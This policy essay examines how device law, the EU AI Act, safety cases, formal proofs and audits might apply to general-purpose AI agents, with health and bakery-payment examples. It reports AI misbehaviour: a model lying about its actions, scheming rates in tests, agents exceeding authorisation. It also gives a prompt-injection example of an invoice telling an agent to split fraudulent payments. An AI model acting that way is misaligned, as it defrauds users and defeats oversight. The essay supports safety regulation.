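With a general-purpose agent, whether device law applies depends on what the user asks for. Booking an eye test is not treatment, but changing an insulin dose is, and the developer finishes its analysis before the user makes the request. The hazards range from giving a wrong dose to sending a private record to an employer. The test population is anyone with a health task, which is nearly everyone. It is also unclear whether asking about insulin is misuse, because managing insulin is an everyday task for millions of people.

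The company could add that the agent is not for treatment. The insulin question would then be misuse, but foreseeable misuse. If the agent were high-risk under the AI Act for some other reason, the company would still have to assess that misuse.

Testers also lack a clear pass mark for open-ended requests. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that the AI Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a standard for judging outputs correct or incorrect. A dose calculation has such a standard, but a request to "sort out my prescriptions" has many acceptable results, and the best one depends on what the patient meant.

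Adding a tool after an agent has been tested can leave much of its possible behavior untested. An agent with four tools can use them in 4¹⁰, or about a million, different sequences over ten steps. A fifth tool raises the number to 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, and about 89% of those sequences include the new tool. Most of them would be pointless, but the developer does not know in advance which ones a user's request will trigger.

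Harmless steps can also add up to harm. Suppose the agent reads in a patient's record that she takes 20 units of insulin. It finds a web page that recommends a higher dose for readings like hers, orders a larger refill, and sends her a reminder to take 24 units tonight. Each step looks like ordinary administration, but together they change her treatment. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, the FDA asks how chains of related actions should affect oversight, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

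Long conversations can drift in the same way. According to Hall Render, the FDA notes that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Suppose that each reply has a 1% chance of turning general information into a personal instruction. In a conversation with 50 replies, the chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

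if the replies are independent. A test that asked single questions would find a rate of only 1%.

A narrow assignment does not guarantee narrow behaviour either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and, when told it was a computer program, tried to contact the company's security team. A list of hazards for a vending machine would not have included the last two behaviours.

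### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space for health conversations within its general chatbot. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is meant to support clinicians' care, not replace it. Users can connect medical records, Apple Health and other wellness apps. OpenAI suggests using it to understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan diets and compare insurance. The service can also turn a meal plan into a shopping list through the grocery company Instacart.

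OpenAI claims that more than 260 physicians helped develop the service and gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. It evaluates the underlying model with HealthBench, its own set of tests, which grades answers against criteria written by physicians. This evidence is more relevant than an examination score, but it comes from the developer and covers only the model. The announcement does not include an error rate for the finished service.

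Under US law, the disclaimer is strong evidence of what OpenAI intends, but the FDA can also consider the rest of the product. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data* reports that marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. The service can also use a person's own laboratory results to personalise its answers. OpenAI knows the demand is large, since it counts more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, though most of their questions may have nothing to do with treatment. The rule that protects manufacturers when doctors find new uses for a device covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification.

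The day before ChatGPT Health launched, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the agency would relax its rules for wearables and wellness software. He described ChatGPT as a product to promote, but warned of major safety concerns, according to B1 TV's *OpenAI lansează o secțiune a ChatGPT pentru probleme medicale*. The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether ChatGPT Health is a device. McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use could bring it under the agency's rules.

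In its August paper, the FDA expressed doubts about disclaimers. A legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) advises companies to reconsider any decision to classify their generative tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction, particularly if the tools give patients health information.

OpenAI did not offer the service in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch. It gave no reason in its announcement, and data protection law could explain the decision just as well as medical device law.

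A disclaimer also does not control what people use a chatbot for. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*, Nguyen (2026) reports seven California lawsuits over GPT-4o, an earlier general model, with claims including wrongful death and assisted suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released the model despite warnings that it was psychologically manipulative.

### Who becomes responsible under the AI Act?

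The AI Act regulates both general-purpose AI models and general-purpose AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A general-purpose system is a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that an agent counts as a system because it adds tools and other software to a model. If one company makes the model and another makes the agent, each has its own duties.

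Nannini and colleagues point out that the same design can face very different rules, because high-risk status depends on how a system is used. An agent that ranks job applicants needs the full set of high-risk evidence, while one that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are dealing with AI.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address providers who avoid naming a use. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted it. The guidelines are not binding, but they would determine intended purpose from the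 provider's whole presentation of the system, much as US device law does.

Article 25 applies when someone other than the developer changes an agent's purpose. If a developer clearly excludes recruitment from its agent's uses and another firm sells the agent as a tool for ranking job applicants, the second firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

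The new provider needs information that may be available only from the original developer. As Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 25(2) after its 2026 amendment, the original developer must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion can therefore keep the original developer out of the high-risk rules and leave the recruitment firm without the evidence it needs to comply.

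Article 25 also fits private users poorly. A "deployer", the Act's term for a person or organisation using a system, does not include someone who uses it for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient who asks a general agent to adjust her insulin at home cannot realistically write a risk management file, even if her request gives the agent a medical use.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents' safety over several turns, places more responsibility on the agent's developer. It argues that when an employee asks a general agent to filter job applications, the employee's involvement does not change the purpose, so the high-risk duties fall on the agent's provider. It also relies on the Commission's draft position that linked actions by several AI systems can make the whole system high-risk. This would close the gap left when each step in a chain is harmless on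 its own. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that the high-risk category could cover all general-purpose models. That category applies to systems rather than models, and the draft lets a provider exclude high-risk uses if it does so clearly and consistently.

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, whatever the models' intended purpose. They must document the models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model may pose "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others.

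According to Gardhouse and colleagues, providers that follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also test models in larger systems with tools, because testing a model only on questions may not show what it could do as an agent.

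The duties for models began to apply in August 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments to the Act, which took effect in July 2026, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, the model behind a general agent in Europe can be subject to duties while the high-risk duties for the agent itself have not started.

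Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these rules assume a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed, a fairly stable level of risk, and clearly defined roles for the companies involved. An agent can weaken all three assumptions. Nannini and colleagues reach the stricter conclusion that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Neither paper tests its claims on an actual compliance file, and no such file could show how authorities apply duties that have not yet begun.

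### Regulating functions, restricting tools or regulating models

One option is to regulate each of an agent's functions separately and ignore its overall purpose, as the FDA's proposed risk grid does. Hall Render notes that care coordination, clinical documentation and messages to patients may fall outside the agency's device rules, while an agent's control of another medical device would fall within them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that "device" should not include functions outside the legal definition.

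This would save the developer of a health agent from seeking device authorisation for its calendar. But it works only for functions the developer can identify, and it can miss harm caused by using them together. In the insulin example, record reading, search, ordering and messaging might each go unreviewed even though together they changed a dose. Reviewers would also have to examine combinations, which brings back the problem of testing millions of sequences.

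Developers can also enforce a narrow purpose with software outside the model. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that needs access to read messages but not to send or delete them. A health agent could likewise have access to appointment bookings but not to prescriptions. These restrictions resemble an operating domain, because conventional software can check which tool the agent is calling and which account it is trying to open. They hold even if the model misinterprets its instructions, provided that the agent cannot change its own permissions.

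However, they make the agent less general, and they control actions better than words. An agent that can send a patient messages can tell her to take the wrong dose. A filter could look for medical advice in the messages, but it would make mistakes. If 1% of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week asked for a change in medication, and a filter blocked 99% of those requests, about 23,000 a week would still get through.

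The remaining option is to regulate the model itself, so that duties apply before anyone chooses a purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some safeguards, such as preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model than in every product built on it. This approach also covers dangerous capabilities that no developer would declare as an intended purpose. But a model provider cannot foresee every set of tools people will connect to the model or every workplace where they will use it. The strictest EU duties also concern large-scale risks from the most capable models. They are not designed to establish whether an agent gives an individual patient the right dose, and they do not apply to weaker models, which could also get the dose wrong.

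*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing US healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices, because the groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their tools. This makes sense when a company sells hospitals a device with a defined use. It is less clear who the maker is when a hospital connects a general model to its own records, adds an ordering tool and writes the instructions.

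The developer of the health agent could combine these options by submitting its dosing function for device review, blocking access to prescriptions, and using a model whose provider has tested it for manipulation. These measures would prevent the agent from ordering the larger refill, but they would not reliably stop it from telling the patient, forty replies into a conversation about breakfast, to take four more units tonight.

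## Could comparable requirements apply to general-purpose agents?

If a declared purpose cannot limit what a general-purpose agent does, regulators could certify something else, such as the checks on its actions or the company that makes it. Any such scheme would need some of the conditions that certifiers of aircraft, cars and medical devices rely on. Those conditions took decades to develop, and only some existed for agents by late 2026.

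### What the older regimes rely on

| Condition | In an older regime | For agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed hazards | Everyone accepts that an infusion pump must not give an overdose | Partly, for catastrophes; hardly at all for everyday harm |
| A bounded domain | Germany first approved Drive Pilot only for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h | Only if someone restricts the agent's tools and accounts |
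| Failure data | Engineers count failures per flying hour | Individual reports, but few rates |
| A stable product | The model stays frozen or changes under an agreed plan | Rarely, because suppliers often update their models |
| Independent review | The Dutch authority ran its own tests of Tesla's system | Mostly voluntary; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA | Starting, under state laws and company schemes |

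Companies come closest to agreement on catastrophic hazards. A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published protocols for finding and reducing severe risks from their models. The companies agree on the topics but not on the thresholds. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined mainly Anthropic's first policy and found no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds.

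There is less agreement about smaller harms. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, discuss a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask what this definition implies for a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. If pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when the harm reaches that threshold, there is no hazard to analyse in an agent that regularly pays the wrong supplier.

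Failure data is also scarce. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' limited use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, so the company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. That September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help engineers list hazards, but to estimate a failure rate, an assessor would also need to know how many tasks the models had performed.

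General-purpose agents change quickly. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A year-long assessment of a model would probably end after its developer had replaced it.

Incident reporting has developed faster than the other conditions. From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). But these reports go to the attorney general as well as the emergency management agency, so a company may worry that a candid report will become evidence against it. Aviation addresses this by separating investigation from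 blame. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says aviation's learning culture is particularly relevant to AI.

### Requiring a readable plan and a separate check

Suppose a bakery gives a general-purpose agent access to its email and bank account so that the agent can pay suppliers. A regulator could require the agent to state each payment in a fixed form before making it, with the payee, account number, amount and invoice number. Conventional software outside the model would check the statement and make the payment only if:

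- the payee and account number match a list that the owner keeps;
- the bakery has not already paid that invoice;
- the payee would receive no more than $500 that day;
- the bakery's automatic payments that day would total no more than $2,000.

The software would send anything else to the owner for approval.

A $420 invoice for flour passes all four checks. Then an email arrives saying that the flour supplier has changed banks, a claim often used in fraud. The new account number is not on the list, so the software asks the owner, who should ring the supplier on a number she already has. Another invoice, for $1,900, contains hidden instructions for the agent to invent five invoice numbers and pay $380 against each. Each payment is below $500, but the software adds them up and stops the second, which would bring the supplier's total to $760.

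These limits cap the loss from automatic payments at $2,000 a day, however badly the agent reasons. If the owner compares the log with the bank statement only once a week, the loss could reach $14,000 before she notices. The cap holds only if the agent has no other way to spend money. An agent that can edit the list of payees, or use a card number saved in a web browser, can get around it.

Approvals work only if the owner reads the requests carefully. The software should show her the old and new account numbers side by side, not rely on the agent's explanation, which may repeat the thief's story. Her approval should cover one exact payment and lapse if the agent changes any detail. If she gets thirty requests a day, she will probably start approving them without reading, so the limits have to be high enough to keep requests rare.

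The log should record the proposed payment, the result of each check, the owner's decision, the model version and the bank's confirmation. It should be stored where the agent cannot alter it. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what agents do in training, and the same technique would work for payment logs.

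When the supplier updates the model, the checking software stays the same, so its tests remain valid. The vendor of the payment agent still has to test how often the new model proposes wrong payments that fall within the limits. By the 3/p rule used for flying hours, 3,000 test invoices without an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A bakery that pays 200 invoices a month could then expect at most about one wrong payment every five months, if the test invoices resemble its real ones and include attempted frauds. The agent should keep using the old model until the new one passes.

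The model's supplier may not do this work. OpenAI revises its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Those reports cover severe risks, which do not include errors in paying for flour.

Under this design, an accredited laboratory could test the checking software, and the bank could refuse payment instructions that arrive by any other route. Tests of every rule at its limits, a search for ways to spend money that bypass the software, and the error rate on test invoices would be sufficient evidence. As with a car's runtime monitor, this requirement favours a modular boundary around the planner, but the planner itself need not be divided into separate parts.

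A regulator could go further and require a readable plan for the whole task, such as "compare flour prices, order 40 sacks, pay on delivery". The checker could then detect a harmful combination of individually harmless steps. But the agent might not follow its plan. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done. The checker should therefore compare the plan with the bank's records.

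The design fails when an agent does something consequential that the regulator did not list. The software can easily recognise a payment, but it would classify the agent's email promising to buy 1,000 sacks of flour only as a message, even though that email may commit the bakery to a much larger sum.

### Requiring a safety case and leaving the architecture open

A regulator could require a safety case but let developers choose any design, as UL 4600 does for cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the system could cause one but its developer has good reason to trust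 it, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability gets harder to make as models become more capable.

For the bakery, the main claim might be that the agent cannot lose more than $2,000 before the owner has a chance to stop it. This depends on several smaller claims: the cap works, the agent has no other way to spend money, the owner reads the log every day, and nobody can change the model without new tests. The assessor would then look for reasons one of these claims might be false. For example, the agent might be able to open a credit account in the bakery's name.

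Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases could be useful for frontier models, but argue that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In many published proposals, developers make the safety case for a finished model at release, whereas engineers in older industries begin it with the design and update it until the product leaves service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that process. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument for its safety.

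Their alternative starts with hazardous events. Their example uses two, a model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, the developer argues separately about the safeguards during development, at deployment and afterwards, records the remaining risk, and names someone responsible for accepting it. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reduced scheming (deliberate deception by a model) from over 10% to under 1%. If that rate carried over from tests to real use, an agent performing 1,000 tasks a day could still scheme in nearly ten of them, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

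That decision is especially hard for the worst outcomes. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that human extinction would have effectively infinite severity, so even a negligible probability would give an infinite risk. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop adding safeguards when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The bakery's owner could use this test to decide whether a second approver is worth the wages. The test is hard to apply to extinction because the benefit of a further safeguard is as hard to value as the risk itself.

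OpenAI has moved part of the safety case earlier in development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

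Under the technical guidelines, as the Indian Express describes them, developers should clean up training tasks so that models are not rewarded for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Developers should also repeatedly attack their own isolated test environments to find gaps, and have a live monitor that can alert an employee and automatically pause a run. The operational guidelines, as Mowshowitz summarises them, include inviting staff to record objections in advance and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

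These guidelines address some of the York criticism because they apply before a model is finished. But they cover training, not deployment, so a complete file could still lack evidence that the agent pays invoices correctly. Mowshowitz considers them a large improvement but doubts that they would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

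By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This process can block a release, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. However, OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, and certification would add an assessor who could reject them.

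An outside assessor would need a standard for sufficient evidence, and none exists yet. Feakins and colleagues identify the lack of established standards from which to derive safety requirements as one of the biggest difficulties. OpenAI says standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until someone writes those definitions, two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case and have no agreed way to settle it.

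The bakery's best evidence concerns the spending cap, which is separate, conventional software. A developer who has to persuade an assessor will probably base more of the argument on parts like this, although a safety case does not formally favour modular planning. A developer of a single network with no outside checks would have to rely much more on tests and on the argument that the model can be trusted.

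### Requiring proof against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a stricter standard. A developer would need a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen. A verifier would then produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

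The bakery's spending cap is simple enough to prove. Let S be the total of automatic payments in the past 24 hours, L the limit of $2,000 and p a proposed payment. The software allows the payment only if

S + p ≤ L.

The total starts at zero. Each permitted payment leaves it at or below L. Between payments, it can only fall, as old payments pass out of the 24-hour period. So the total never exceeds L, whatever the agent proposes.

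This proof assumes the software handles one payment at a time. Suppose the total is $1,700 and two payments of $250 arrive at the same instant. If the software checks both before recording either, it approves both because each appears to bring the total to $1,950, and the bakery spends $2,200. The mathematics was correct, but the world model left out simultaneous payments. Engineers who notice the omission can fix it by making the second payment wait until the first is recorded.

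More generally, the probability of a violation is at most

(probability of a violation if the world model is right) + (probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters).

If a proof reduces the first term to one in a billion but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, they can claim only that the probability is below about 1%. They would gain much more by checking the world model than by improving the proof.

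Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. How detailed the model must be depends on the specification and on where the system will work, and the model can deliberately overestimate an action's possible effects for safety. Such a model is workable for a cap on payments. A specification that the bakery pays only for flour it ordered and received would need a model of deliveries, staff and fraud. A general agent that can write to anyone and run software would need a model of almost everything those messages and programs could affect.

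Critics doubt that the method will extend that far. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) calls a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible". It proposes instead a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for modest software. The ACAS Xu proofs took hours for networks of 300 nodes with precisely defined inputs. Verifying each proposed action instead of the network, as a runtime monitor does, would avoid the problem of scale but still require a specification and a world model.

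If a regulator adopted this standard, a small program could check each proof automatically. Experts in banking and in the bakery's business would have to examine the specification and world model, and the evidence would have to include tests of the world model against real transactions. The design favours modularity more than a safety case does, because the specification, world model and verifier must be separate and readable, though the planner that proposes the payments could still be a single network.

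### Auditing the company

Illinois has chosen to examine AI developers under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It became the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, from January 2028, pay for an independent annual audit of their compliance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. It also requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

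California followed in September with two laws. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An analysis for a California Assembly committee, written before the final vote on SB 813, describes two kinds of audit. One checks compliance with state law, and the other assesses a system or model against an advanced safety standard. The second kind could come closer to certifying a product if someone writes a suitable standard.

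Regulators in aviation and medical devices have assessed organisations as well as products. An airline needs an operator's certificate in addition to certified aircraft. In 2017, the FDA began a pilot with nine companies to test a similar approach for medical software, which would have let trusted developers release products with less review. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach would require new legislation.

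An auditor in Illinois would examine test records, interview employees and check whether the developer followed its own framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. A developer can no longer satisfy the state just by publishing a good policy. But a company with a weak framework could pass by following it exactly.

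A yearly audit also usually comes too late to stop a bad release. A developer that releases a model every month will have released twelve by the time the auditor returns to check whether it tested them properly. This makes an audit more useful for correcting a company's habits than for approving a particular agent.

The bakery would gain little from the Illinois law, which concerns catastrophic risk. An auditor with a wider remit could sample the payment vendor's updates, check that each new model passed the test on the 3,000 invoices before release, and find out what the vendor did about reported errors. These checks favour developers who keep good records, whether they use a modular planner or a single network, though modular software can make some of those records easier to produce.

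### Is certification worth the cost?

Supporters of certification point to aviation, where no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. They also cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorised. Shahidi told The Straits Times that strong safety rules can enable innovation because people are more willing to adopt technology when they trust that someone is managing its risks. He urged AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe the way aviation often had to.

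Aviation's record shows that a certified industry can become extremely safe, but not how much certification contributed. Airlines also became safer through better engines, pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigations. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, gave the newspaper another reason for caution. He said nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement about how far AI developers should put safety first.

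Some of the largest developers now ask for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled standards and effects on open-source work. Open-source models are particularly hard to regulate because anyone can retrain a published model, and the original developer cannot make them repeat its tests.

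Critics can call the large companies' support self-interested, because fixed costs weigh more on small competitors. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, and a company with $10 million 10%. The Illinois law avoids much of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Standards could still favour the incumbents who help write them. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

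Delay is a burden for large companies too. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases. It adopted them without a certification law, so the added burden of such a law would depend on how much it required beyond what careful developers already do.

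Rules can also lock in the designs that were current when they were written. Structural coverage made sense for conventional aircraft software but provides almost no information about a neural network. AI also changes faster than aircraft software. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook because it considered the rulebook outdated. A legislature would probably take longer to change a statute.

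Sometimes, however, a rule is meant to preserve an older design. OpenAI's monitors work better when a model writes out its reasoning in readable words. A rule requiring readable reasoning could block a more efficient model that reasons in some other form, and critics would reasonably call this entrenchment. But the rule would also preserve one of the few ways to detect that an agent plans to cheat. To block fewer models, a regulator could require readable reasoning only for agents with access to consequential tools.

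All four designs could comply only on paper. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision already made. The bakery's vendor could do the same by testing each update on 3,000 easy invoices, or by recording thousands of approvals from an owner who never read what they were approving. An assessor can make this harder by writing some of the test invoices, keeping them secret, and including a few false account numbers to see whether the owner notices.

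Regulators could also match requirements to the harm an agent can do. Dennis Yap, who runs the Singaporean company AI Seer, told The Straits Times that large AI companies should carry the heaviest obligations, and noted that a small radio-controlled plane should not face the same rules as an Airbus A380. His comparison supports a slightly different rule, based on potential harm rather than company size, because aviation authorities look at what an aircraft could do in a crash, and a small company can build a large aircraft. For payment agents, requirements could depend on how much money the agent can move before a person intervenes and how much of it the bank can recover. The bakery's agent would then need a cap and a log, while an agent that a small firm sold to manage a hospital's accounts would need an outside assessment.
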